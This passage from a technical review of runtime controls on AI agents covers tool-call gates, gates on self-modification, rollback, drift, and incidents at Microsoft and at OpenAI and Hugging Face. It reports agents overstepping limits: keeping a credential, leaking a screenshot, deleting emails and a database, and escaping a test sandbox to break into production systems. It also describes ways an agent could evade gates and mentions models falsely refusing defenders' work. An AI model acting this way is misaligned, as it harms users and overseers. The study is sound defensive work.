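The monitor cannot enforce a token budget during a model call, because it receives the token count only after the call has finished. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. A designer can reduce the overshoot by setting a maximum length for each call and refusing any call whose maximum exceeds the remaining budget. Ye and Tan still class cost ceilings of this kind as approximate.

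Their largest experiment had one agent write programs and another review them, using Gemini 2.5 models on 70 problems. Pairs under a contract could use 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision. The others had six rounds and no token limit. Pairs under a contract used 90% fewer tokens on average (3,461, compared with 34,606) and solved 37 problems, compared with 42 for the others. That difference is not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

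The token cap itself can hardly explain the saving, because average use was only 7% of the cap. The agents under contract also received running updates on their budget, which is a soft guardrail, and had fewer rounds. The experiment cannot separate these effects.

### What the tests measured

The table gives the main results for each design.

| Design | Test | Forbidden actions or overuse | Effect on useful work | Added delay or cost |
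|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Coding agent, 750 risky instructions | Rules flagged 333 of 422 attempts to run code | No harmless tasks in the test | About 3 ms per check |
| AgentSpec | Household robot agent, ten kinds of hazard | Hazardous tasks completed fell from as much as 79% to 0% | Safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% | About 1 ms per check |
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Roughly unchanged | Extra model calls; 6% of rule changes were expansions needing approval |
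| Progent | ASB, another prompt-injection benchmark, GPT-4o | Successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9% | Roughly unchanged | Extra model calls |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | Nearly all attacks failed | Accounts differ | A second model and a special interpreter |
| VIGIL | 152 recorded runs, some by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Detected 69 of 72 violating runs | Flagged 8 of 80 harmless runs | 4.4 seconds per run |
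| SARC | Simulation of 1,000 purchase orders | Orders over the limit fell from 26.8 to 0 | About 160 orders went to a person | 21 ms per step, an assumed figure |
| Agent Contracts | 70 programming problems, Gemini 2.5 | Token use fell by 90% | Problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9% | A net saving |

These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the designs. Progent's percentages are shares of attacks that succeeded against a running agent. VIGIL's are shares of finished runs that it classified correctly, so they do not show whether a blocked agent would still have completed its task. AgentSpec's coding test contained only dangerous requests, so a rule that blocked all code would have scored perfectly.

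The delays aren't comparable either. AgentSpec's delay of a few milliseconds includes the check but not the wait for a user's answer. Of VIGIL's 4.4 seconds, 4.05 are spent using a language model to translate written instructions into rules, and the check itself takes about a quarter of a second.

Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec stopped over 90% of unsafe code, but it flagged 333 of 422 programs, which is 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent ran code but never wrote the flaw the rule was meant to detect. The researchers then inspected the 333 flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless.

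Progent's 1.0% attack success rate comes from a setup that automatically approved every expansion of permissions. Shi and colleagues chose this setup to imitate a careless user, which makes Progent's defence against attacks more impressive. But it also means the main test ran without the guarantee against growing permissions. Rules that the model wrote at the start and never changed already cut successful attacks to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

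*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an undefended agent's, but Shi and colleagues, who built a rival system, write that CaMeL makes agents less useful and requires changes to their internal design.

Li and colleagues ran AgentSpec and Progent on VIGIL's test cases, which is the nearest thing to a fair comparison. Of the 72 violating runs, AgentSpec caught 34 and Progent caught 40, but Progent also flagged 47 of the 80 harmless runs. The test favored VIGIL because many of the violations depended on the order of several steps, which VIGIL was built to check, and because its developers adapted the other two systems themselves. On AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the violation, the three systems each caught between 285 and 298 of 300.

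Claude Opus 4.6, a separate language model acting as a judge, read the same 152 runs. It caught 48 of the 72 violations and flagged only five harmless runs. On rules about sequences, the solver outperformed the judge by missing fewer violations, not by making fewer false blocks.

### Who writes the rules, and how they go wrong

Every design needs a person or a program to decide what the agent may do, and language models now do much of this work. Progent uses a model to write rules for each task, in addition to fixed rules that an organisation can set for all tasks. VIGIL uses a model to translate the instructions that come with a skill. In Agent Contracts, an agent in charge of others drafts their budgets. Besanson describes a slower process for regulated work, in which lawyers, compliance staff, engineers and people who know the business agree on each rule and record its owner, approval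 and history of changes.

Wang and colleagues tested how well OpenAI's o1 model could write AgentSpec rules. Its rules caught 87% of risky code in cases it had not seen. They prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios, while hand-written rules prevented them in all eight. For the household robot, the paper reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. So almost everything the rules stopped was dangerous, but they missed 29% of the dangerous tasks. (A table in the paper gives 95.56% as the share of dangerous cases stopped, which cannot be right if the recall is correct.)

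The individual mistakes are more instructive than the percentages. When asked to prevent unsafe pouring, o1 banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant. When asked to protect important configuration files, it protected the ones in its examples but missed similar ones. Its rule against collisions made the car brake sharply for any obstacle within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule adjusted the following distance. VIGIL's translator made a similar error with a calendar skill. The skill's instructions restricted bulk changes, but the translated rule omitted the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving one appointment.

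Lists of permitted actions can also block harmless calls that they omit. This caused all 47 of Progent's false alarms in VIGIL's test, because the written instructions rarely name every safe command. Progent also missed some attacks on ASB, most of which used tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that people could have told these tools apart without knowing beforehand which ones to trust.

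*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which are hard to write by hand. It also warns that malicious text in a tool's output could lead the system to relax its own rules. Progent's solver check guards against this if the approver refuses bad expansions, but it can't show that the rules are correct or complete, because it only compares new rules with old ones.

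Sometimes nobody has written the necessary rule. Li and colleagues ran VIGIL on 216 runs that used published skills, with dummy programs in place of outside tools, and confirmed 34 violations among 44 alerts. In one case, an agent kept resubmitting failed jobs to a GPU cluster because NVIDIA's instructions set no limit on retries. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem. This is a small example of unauthorised growth in computing use, which can happen without a malicious or clever agent.

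### Would the rules hold for an agent that changes itself?

Most of these tests concern mistakes or malicious text from outside. Shi and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot change the agent's model or its system prompt, but a self-modifying agent may change either one. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety, lists self-evolving agents and runtime monitoring among the open challenges.

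Two small results are more direct. In VIGIL's study of published skills, an agent ignored a soft guardrail, the instruction in Microsoft's skill never to overwrite an existing AGENTS.md (a startup rules file of the kind described earlier). VIGIL identified the call that a live gate would have blocked. In AgentSpec's coding test, 30 instructions asked the agent to add a risky command to the file that configures every new shell session. The agent tried once, and the rule caught it. Both actions targeted files that later sessions would read or run, and ordinary file rules were enough to detect them. But these are only two cases, and neither agent was trying to improve itself.

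Progent's tests with different models offer indirect evidence about self-modifying agents. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the rules throughout and changed the model that ran the agent. Attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. For a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection, the rate fell from 4.8% to 0.3%. A gate that works for several models without redesign is more likely to keep working when an agent's weights change. However, these were finished commercial or research models, and none had changed in response to the gate.

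SARC's most encouraging result comes from a simulation that Besanson reran with faulty checks. When the rules missed 10% of violations and enforcement failed 5% of the time, 3.66 forbidden orders per run got through, compared with 26.8 under the audit alone. Besanson concludes that the remaining violations depend on errors in the checks and not on how many opportunities the agent has. This holds in the simulation because the error rates are fixed. An agent that learns which requests the checks misread could make more of those requests, and the error rate would rise as the agent improved.

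Besanson describes how an agent can also get around a rule by passing a forbidden task to a helper without that restriction. To prevent this, SARC makes helpers inherit their parent's rules and limits them to permissions that every agent in the chain holds. This design is sensible for agents that copy themselves or start others, but Besanson's simulation does not test it.

New tools are probably the hardest case for gates that check tool calls. In one of VIGIL's three misses, a script wrote an archive and then deleted the source file without the integrity check that the rules required between those steps. Both steps ran inside the script, so VIGIL checked only a single ordinary command. Progent has a similar gap when users install it as a go-between for outside tools, because it then cannot check the agent's built-in tools. An agent that writes its own scripts can move more and more of its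 work to where the gate cannot check it, so the same rules cover less of what the agent does. Closing the gap requires confining the agent's whole process, as described earlier.

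## Experiments with checks on an agent's changes to itself

A gate on tool calls checks what an agent does, whatever instructions the agent has written for itself. Engineers can also place a gate earlier, to check the agent's proposed changes to itself before they are adopted. The agent writes the change, a separate evaluator tests it, and software outside the agent decides whether to keep it. The Darwin Gödel Machine worked roughly like this in a laboratory search for better coding agents. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built such a gate for an agent that keeps working while it changes.

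### The four stages of the Self-Healing Harness

The Harness is a layer of software around an agent whose weights stay fixed. The agent can propose new operating rules for itself, such as "verify the target path before any destructive action", which it can look up in later sessions. Each rule goes through four stages.

1. Detect. After every turn, an evaluator scores the agent's progress from 0 to 1. A single low score does not count as a failure, because a long job often looks bad halfway through. The Harness reacts if ten scored steps pass without a gain of at least 0.02 while the best score is still below 0.5, or if the score falls more than 0.15 below its best. It then examines the latest step for a definite error, such as a wrong tool call, and if it finds one, it stores the session as a test case.
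2. Notice. The Harness writes its finding to a workspace outside the agent's conversation, where the agent can open it.
3. Heal. The agent reads the notice, inspects the record of the failure and writes a candidate rule.
4. Validate. The Harness reruns up to three stored failures with the candidate rule in force, along with up to two protected cases, which are stored sessions that scored well on at least one measure. It keeps the rule only if the relevant score rises by at least 0.05 on one of the failures and no score on any rerun case falls by 0.05 or more.

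When reruns are impossible or inconclusive, the Harness monitors the next three sessions instead and keeps the rule if the failure stops or becomes clearly less frequent. This forward trial has no protected cases, so it cannot detect damage the rule causes elsewhere. Another check, the corpus guard, reruns all stored cases with all active rules applied together.

A candidate rule influences the agent's live work during its forward trial, because otherwise the trial would have nothing to measure. The gate therefore controls whether the agent keeps a rule, but it doesn't stop an untested rule from affecting that work. If a bad rule could lead to a payment or a deletion, the agent still needs a gate on its tool calls.

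### What the agent must not be able to edit

The design assumes that the agent cannot edit the evaluator, the gate, the stored test cases or the record of promotions. Otherwise, it could change the evaluator to raise its own scores, change the gate to permit larger losses, or delete any test case that a favoured rule made worse. It could also make a rejected rule look approved by editing the promotion record, which lists the case and the improvement that justified each rule.

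Tayebati and colleagues keep all four out of reach of the agent's tools. They assume that the agent is not trying to get around the gate, and they offer no defence against an agent that stores its new behaviour somewhere the gate does not check. A coding agent with an ordinary command line might do this unintentionally by writing a note in a project folder. For complete mediation, the gate must check every change to the agent's behaviour, just as a gate on tool calls must check every action.

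The agent influences which test cases exist even if it doesn't edit them. The Harness stores only sessions in which something went wrong, and its protected cases are the parts of those sessions that went well. If the agent has always done a task perfectly, the collection has no test for it, so a new rule could make the agent worse at that task without failing any test.

### What the gate rejected

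The experiments ran the same agent with and without the Harness, keeping the model, prompts and task order the same. Four models (the Terra and Luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) each worked through four sets of tasks: 168 tasks in simulated everyday apps (AppWorld), ten command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench), 50 customer-service dialogues for an airline, and 114 for a shop. This gave 16 comparisons, with four attempts at each task.

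The average task-completion score was higher with the Harness in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically clear. In the largest comparison, GPT-5.6 Terra's score on AppWorld rose from 0.701 to 0.723. The share of tasks the agent completed on all four attempts rose in 12 comparisons and stayed the same in the other four.

The rejected rules are more informative about the gate. Agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the Harness kept 1,244. It rejected 383 of the others based on reruns, and 211 of those (55%) had helped with the failure that prompted them but made something else worse. A gate that checked only whether a rule fixed its original problem would have kept all 211. The Harness probably missed other damage of this kind because it had at most two protected cases per round. Some of the 211 may be false alarms, because an agent's score can vary from run to run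 and nobody measured how often a second rerun would give the same verdict.

Many of the rules that the Harness kept had been tested less strictly. It promoted 420 rules based on reruns and, according to the paper, all the others based on forward trials. If so, 824 of the 1,244 rules were never tested on a protected case. The true number may be lower, because the paper's log of validation events lists only 439 forward-trial events outside Terminal-Bench. On Terminal-Bench, where reruns were impossible, the Harness kept all 70 proposed rules.

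Total spending rose to 1.72 times the baseline. The delay was a bigger drawback. With GPT-5.6 Terra, attempts at AppWorld tasks averaged 109 seconds instead of 17, mostly because the agent had to wait for the evaluator after each turn.

The experiment did not test an agent that writes rules and adopts them immediately, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the gate and how much from having rules at all. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison close to the missing one in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*. Their agent, built on Tencent's model Hy3, wrote short texts called skills after each of five rounds of command-line tasks and used them in later rounds.

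| | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Skills in use at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every skill adopted | 48% solved | 62% | 50% | 179 |
| Skills adopted after tests | 52% | 62% | 72% | 37 |

The gate's first stage checks a skill's format, compares the agent's results on reserved tasks with and without the skill, and uses a language model to look for invented facts or contradictions. The second stage adds a skill only if the whole set of skills performs better with it. Without the second stage, the final result was 64% instead of 72%, so some skills that were harmless alone lowered performance when combined.

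These percentages were measured on the same 50 tasks the skills were learned from, and their confidence intervals are about 30 points wide. The gate's advantage was smaller on 200 short command-line problems from another benchmark. The agent scored 69.0% with gated skills and 65.5% with ungated ones, while the starting agent scored 57.5%. Adopting every skill therefore still helped on short tasks, and the case for the gate is stronger where the work takes many steps.

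Some systems use checks that need much less compute. *Harmony Harness* (2026) tests whether a modified scaffold still loads and runs, which takes between a few seconds and a few minutes and requires no language model. The agent gets one chance to repair a failed version before the system restores the last valid one. Only versions that pass go on to the performance tests, which need more compute. This order is sensible, but a scaffold that had lost its logging code could pass the initial tests.

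### HarnessMutation and the change contract

Garralda-Barrio (2026), in *Governed Evolution of Agent Runtimes through Executable Operational Cognition*, proposes a broader scheme called HarnessMutation. It covers changes to prompts, workflows, memory rules, tools and tests. Every proposed change carries a contract that states:

- which component it modifies;
- which failure it should fix;
- what improvement to expect;
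- what must stay the same;
- which test could prove the change wrong;
- under which conditions to undo it.

In Garralda-Barrio's example, an agent writes a script to tidy inconsistent input data. The script's contract might specify that it should reduce the number of rejected records, that it must not lose any records, that it must be tested on a set of awkward files, and that it must be removed if errors exceed 1%. The script would start as "experimental" and could advance to "validated", "trusted" and "canonical", or end as "deprecated". A graph records which test led to the script's approval, which earlier version it came from and which other components depend on it.

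HarnessMutation compares competing versions by adding weighted scores for quality, robustness, consistency in validation and usefulness for later tasks, then subtracting the cost. A large gain in quality can therefore make up for a loss in robustness unless a separate constraint prevents this. The Self-Healing Harness is stricter because no improvement can offset a drop of 0.05 on a protected case.

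Garralda-Barrio describes HarnessMutation as a conceptual framework, reports no large benchmark, and says that the accompanying code is not empirical validation. A runtime could automatically roll back a change whenever a condition in the contract is met, but the paper has no data on how often this would happen or whether it would restore the agent's earlier behavior.

The scheme also allows changes to the evaluators and benchmarks, which the Self-Healing Harness puts off limits. Garralda-Barrio recognises that a flawed evaluator can reward the wrong behaviour. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), the survey he builds on, recommends stronger governance of such changes than of ordinary code repairs, with isolated tests and a person to decide on the risky ones. That is not enough for a hard limit, which should require a person to approve every change the agent proposes to its own evaluator, including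 those an automatic check classes as low risk.

### Separating training from deployment

None of these experiments lets an agent change its weights. Irregular's coding agent, however, retrained and replaced its own model. Irregular argues that training and deployment can each be legitimate engineering, while their combination produces lasting changes that nobody separately authorised. It recommends controls on whether the agent's task includes changing the model at all, and on how someone evaluates and approves the resulting model. Engineers can implement these recommendations as four controls.

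A read-only weight store lets the agent's account load the current model but not overwrite it. By itself, this doesn't prevent the agent from copying the weights, training the copy and pointing the server to the new file.

Giving training and deployment to separate accounts closes that route. The account that runs training jobs can write only to a holding area, and a second account, which the agent cannot use, moves files from there into service. The separation fails if the agent can start a helper that has access to the deployment account.

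A signed release ties an approval to one exact file. The approver's software computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Before loading a model, the server recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so the server refuses the file. The agent must not have access to the key or be able to edit the server's check. Pillar Security's *Agentic System Self-Modification* recommends similar integrity checks for an agent's code and configuration, along with write protection and approval of changes.

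Evaluation before replacement keeps a new model in a test environment until someone has compared it with the old one. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) applies this principle to robots and other embodied agents by treating every new version of a capability as a candidate for deployment. In Irregular's case, the retrained model would have passed a test of the application's answers alone, even though it no longer refused what the old model had refused.

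The weight store, the separate accounts and the signature check enforce exact rules. The evaluation is only as reliable as its tests, and a valid signature proves only that the file is the one somebody approved. Irregular warns that the full effects of training are difficult to determine. The exact controls are still worth having because they prevent an agent from skipping the evaluation.

### What rollback leaves behind

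Engineers will want to undo a change if the tests before adoption missed a problem. *Co-Harness* (2026) keeps every version of an agent's scaffold in a registry, with a record of what changed and why, so that engineers can restore any version. Restoring a file is easier than removing what the agent learned or wrote while the file was in use.

Shang and colleagues tested this on the agent that had adopted every skill, whose success rate had fallen by 12.3 percentage points between the third and fifth rounds. Deleting the eight skills they identified as harmful recovered only 1.7 points, because the agent had drawn on those skills when writing later ones and had copied their mistakes. In one case, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts in the version-control program Git led to two more, on merging and rebasing. Those two remained after the researchers deleted the original, and the agent kept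 failing four of seven Git-related test tasks.

Deleting the harmful skills and all their descendants recovered 6.7 points, a little over half the loss. Identifying the descendants required a record of which skills the agent had in view when it wrote each new one, which existing skill libraries don't keep. HarnessMutation's graph would help only if it recorded everything the agent had read, since a skill can inherit a mistake from a text it never cites.

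Shang and colleagues tested deleting selected skills but not restoring a complete earlier set, so their experiment does not establish their conclusion that no later operation could restore the earlier state. The agent had scored 62.3% with its third-round skills, and the weights never changed, so reloading that set should bring back about the same performance. Reloading it would also discard everything useful the agent had learned since. The restored set would probably include the faulty Git skill, because the agent wrote it in the third round, and the same mistakes could spread again.

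A complete snapshot must cover every part of the agent that can carry a change. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, edited the self-description of an agent built on GPT-4.1 mini, changing it from careful to decisive, and let the agent gather memories from users who rewarded speed. The researcher then restored the old self-description but kept the memories. Another model rated how strongly the agent's answers showed the decisive style. The rating was 2.0 originally, 7.0 after the edit and the memories, and 5.4 after the restoration, so the share of the shift that survived was

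$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68.$$

The experiment used only five evaluation tasks. It also had no control agent that gathered the same memories under the original self-description, so the users' preferences alone, without the edit, may have caused the remaining shift in behavior. Either way, comparing the self-description with the approved version would have shown no difference, even though the agent still behaved differently.

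Tallam concludes that the longer a change stays in force, the more memories and training data it influences, and the less a late reversal achieves. Restoring the old weights file restores the old model exactly, but any notes, skills or code that the altered model wrote will remain.

### Fifty changes that each pass

Suppose an agent refuses 95% of the harmful requests in a safety test. Each change it makes to itself lowers this score by 0.2 percentage points, and the gate accepts any change that lowers the score by no more than 0.5 points compared with the previous version.

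| After change | Safety score | Drop from the previous version | Drop from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 94.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 94.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 93.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 85.0 | 0.2 | 10.0 |

All 50 changes pass. By the end, the agent complies with 15% of harmful requests, up from 5%, and the total loss is 20 times the tolerance. If the gate had compared each version with the original, it would have rejected the third change. Tallam calls this sort of decline "compositional drift", in which reasonable local updates add up to behaviour nobody authorised.

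The example assumes that the gate measures the score perfectly, but a real test has a limited number of cases, so chance affects the result. If evaluators draw a fresh sample of requests for each version, they need about 95,000 requests per version for a drop of 0.2 points to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance. For the total drop of ten points, they need about 70. Giving both versions the same requests would reduce the number needed to detect the smaller drop, but comparing with the original would still take far fewer. A test too small to detect the drop from a single change can therefore detect the total drop, provided that someone has kept the original scores.

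Tayebati and colleagues observed similar drift. With GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, the Harness started 0.017 above the baseline and ended 0.016 below it, while the average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. Each rule had passed the gate individually. Of the five runs with data over time, only this one had a statistically clear decline, and the advantage over the baseline grew in three.

The corpus guard did not detect the decline. It compares each stored case with the score recorded when the Harness first captured it, and reacts only when a single case drops by at least 0.05. The decline was about 0.03, spread over many tasks, most of which were not among the stored cases. The agent also looks up only some of its rules in each session, and fifty rules form 1,225 possible pairs, so a rerun may not reproduce the combination that causes trouble in live work.

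A designer can make drift harder by comparing every version with a fixed original, setting a limit on the total loss, and adding new test cases that the agent has never influenced. A cap on the number of active rules, which the Harness lacked, would also help. The gate can also block further self-changes after ten until a full evaluation has been run, though that evaluation can still miss a behaviour that no test covers.

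## Deployed agents and the incidents in which limits failed

An agent in daily use will sooner or later do something that none of its tests covered. Microsoft published an unusually frank account of this on 21 August 2026, after a year of running its Azure SRE Agent. The product investigates faults in companies' cloud services and can repair them, so it needs access to live systems. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping such services running.)

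### Four mishaps at Microsoft

Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, two engineers at Microsoft, describe four mishaps that changed the product's design. None involved an attacker.

- In an early test, the agent's short-lived login to a code-hosting site expired. The agent obtained a new login, with a researcher completing the last step, and saved it for reuse. Microsoft had reserved the issuing of logins for the software around the agent.
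- An agent that had no tool for reading images sent a test screenshot to a free service on the public internet. With a real customer's screenshot, this would have been a data leak.
- An agent came across a password or similar secret in a customer's code. It repeated the secret in its report and also stored it in memory, along with a reminder to leave it alone.
- An agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent went ahead because the situation resembled a past one in which a shutdown had been safe.

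The first mishap is a small case of autonomous growth, because the agent gained a lasting permission that nobody had meant to give it. The researcher who completed the login was present but didn't prevent it. The last two mishaps involve the agent's memory, the part of itself that a commercial agent changes most often. The shutdown also resembles what Shao and colleagues found with invented case histories, where models repeated whatever had worked before.

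Mehta and Agarwal concluded that they had to assume the agent would eventually do anything its environment permitted, so they moved the controls to where the agent could not read or edit them.

### Isolation and borrowed credentials

In the first design, the control software, the agent's scripts and the credentials were all on one machine. Microsoft has since split the system in two. The model's reasoning and the control software run in a trusted environment, while commands and agent-written code run in a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. The agent may freely install packages, start programs and edit files inside that virtual machine, but the rules, the login procedures and the list of available tools are outside it.

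Outgoing connections from the virtual machine are blocked by default, so an agent that tries to send a screenshot to an unknown service will fail. Customers should still check this setting, because in June 2026 Microsoft's network guide listed "Unrestricted" as the default mode and recommended a stricter one for production use. Either the default changed over the summer or the two texts describe different boundaries.

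Isolation does not remove the need for credentials, because the agent's tools have to log in to the systems they repair. Microsoft's rule is that the virtual machine may use credentials but never hold them. Suppose the agent wants to upload a code change:

1. The upload tool asks for a credential in the usual way and receives a placeholder, which is worthless anywhere else.
2. The tool sends its request, with the placeholder, to a proxy outside the virtual machine.
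3. The proxy checks that the placeholder belongs to this tool call, this destination and this operation, and that nobody has used it before.
4. If everything matches, the proxy inserts a real, short-lived credential into the outgoing request.

The agent never receives the real credential, so it cannot save it for later. It gets a placeholder that works for only one action. This is stricter than the expiring tokens that the Protocol Institute recommends, because a ten-minute token can be used for many actions before it expires.

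Secrets can also reach the agent in ordinary data, such as a log file that contains a password. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes these secrets before the model reads the text. The filter removes only the secrets it recognises, so it can miss some, whereas the proxy applies an exact rule.

When several people share an agent, each user's role also limits which tools the agent has in that session, what it can reach, and which memories it can read or write. The agent can never widen its user's authority. Without the limit on memory, a junior user could teach a shared agent a habit that later affects an administrator's session. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, customers also choose a permission level for the agent itself. At the lower level, the agent can only read, and must ask for temporary extra rights before it acts.

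### What people still approve

As of August 2026, the product lets the agent read without approval, requires a person to approve every change, and blocks deletions outright. Even so, the virtual machine in the fourth mishap shut down through a route that the approval policy did not cover. The system's engineers had been looking for such failures of complete mediation.

Mehta and Agarwal consider the approval rule safe but crude. It requires approval both for restarting a disposable test machine, which is routine, and for restarting one that a hospital or bank depends on, which may not be. If people must approve every action, they are still operating the system manually. The engineers are therefore building a separate guard that scores each action by what it does, what it affects, and how good the evidence for it is. Low-risk actions would go ahead, and the rest would wait for approval. The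 engineers describe this guard as the least settled part of the design and want to keep human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences.

The guard would reduce waiting but lose some certainty, because it relies on judgment. The shutdown, however, could be controlled without judgment, because "No shutdown unless all five checks have returned a result in this run" is a safety property that a gate could enforce by recording five yes-or-no facts. Scoring seems more useful for actions without a checklist.

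Microsoft publishes no figures on how many actions the boundaries block, how often people refuse a request, or whether mishaps have become rarer. Its engineers list gaps they recently closed. One let the agent perform a blocked action through a different channel. Another let an outside tool server expand what it offered after Microsoft's customers had approved it. The principle behind the limits stayed the same all year, but engineers had to keep repairing the software that enforced it.

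### A deleted database and a deleted inbox

*Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) recounts two cases from early 2026 involving agents with less protection. In February, an OpenClaw agent used by Summer Yue, who works on AI at Meta, began deleting her emails in bulk and continued after she told it to stop. In April, a company founder said that a coding agent in the editor Cursor, running a Claude Opus model, had deleted his company's production database and all its backups with a single request to a cloud provider. According to press reports that Lambert links to, Yue lost about 200 emails, and the database deletion took nine seconds.

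In both cases the guardrail was soft. Yue's order to stop was only more input text, which the model could fail to follow, and nine seconds is too short for anyone to intervene.

Lambert thinks the control he built for his own assistant would have prevented both incidents. His software treats every tool as able to change data unless the tool is marked read-only. When the model calls such a tool, the software holds the call and shows it to the user, who has ten minutes to confirm. The confirmation applies only to the exact call the user saw. The software also holds calls to any new tool he forgets to label, so labelling mistakes tend to cause delay instead of damage.

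He is probably right about the emails. His software shows at most six similar calls at once, so deleting 200 emails would have taken 34 confirmations, and Yue would have had to approve the first batch before any were deleted. A cap of, say, ten deletions an hour would also have limited the loss, without requiring her approval.

It is less clear that a gate on listed tools would have protected the database, because a coding agent with a command line usually has routes that such a gate does not cover. A narrower credential would have been more reliable. If the agent's login had not had permission to delete backups, the request would have failed whichever route the agent used. A single request could destroy both the database and its backups, which suggests that the same credential covered both, though the public account comes from the founder and may leave out details.

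Lambert's design is weaker when other people write the tools, because each tool's author declares whether it is read-only, and a careless or dishonest author can label it wrongly. Lambert can rely on the labels because he wrote his own tools. His assistant also cannot change anything while he is away, a restriction that he accepts but many companies would not.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to August 2026

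In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment built to keep them off the internet and broke into production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured hacking ability, and OpenAI ran it without some of the safeguards that its customers' models have, so that the results would show what the models could do. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

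The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that the company published with it on 26 August.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent communicating with others, and agents reaching the internet, against the rules of their tests |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
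| 5 July | After agent activity causes an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident and takes the affected service offline |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 9–13 July | The intrusion at Hugging Face |
| About 13 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and cuts it off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
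| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Published accounts differ on several of these dates, mostly because they refer to different events. OpenAI dates the agents' return to the internet to 8 July and the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. Hugging Face's reconstruction, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. It includes the agents' early activity as well as the successful break-in.

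Nobody gives an exact date for the detection. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, places it "earlier this week". The last recorded action came on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access, so Monday is the most likely day.

Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which is based on a talk OpenAI gave in early August, gives 16 July as the date OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face. The later technical report gives 17 July, and it is the better source because OpenAI had finished its investigation by then. OpenAI's summary also lists the repair of the damaged service under 8 July, but the log in the technical report shows the service back online on 6 July.

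More importantly, Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. In its disclosure of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This is accurate for the alert of 19 July, which concerned OpenAI's own systems, but by then Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion on its side and published an account of it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI was unaware of the breach for a week, which is right if one counts from the end of the breach on 13 July. The gap is eleven days if one counts from the agents' first recorded action at Hugging Face.

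### Warnings that did not stop the tests

The events before the intrusion matter more to the case for hard limits. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that staff saw the agents' behaviour in late May and again on 27 June. The second time, the monitoring tool worked and responders correctly identified the source, but the test carried on. After the outage, OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and restarted the tests within two days. The leaders handling that incident did not know how much the agents were communicating or what it meant.

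The first failure was in interpretation. Several people each knew part of what was happening, but no rule required any of them to stop the tests.

The volume of messages later made the problem worse. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that OpenAI asked to examine the models' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged 70,000 messages, according to Forlini. If those messages all fell within the seven days, the agents sent about 10,000 a day. A person reading one every ten seconds for eight hours would get through fewer than 3,000. A small team could have read them all, but only if someone had known they were worth reading.

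Hugging Face had a similar number of records to analyze, more than 17,000 events. Its staff used language models to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. They first tried commercial models, which refused to help because the material looked like an attack, so they had to switch to an open-weights model on their own computers. The refusals were false blocks that delayed the defenders during an emergency.

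OpenAI also examined what had driven the agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that the agents discussed with one another. Agents pushed hardest against their limits when they could not finish the work within them. In Shawn Ray's live test of gates, a refusal sometimes led an agent to try something else, which is a milder version of the same effect. A designer who blocks a route should therefore also give the agent an acceptable way to give up.

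### What OpenAI changed

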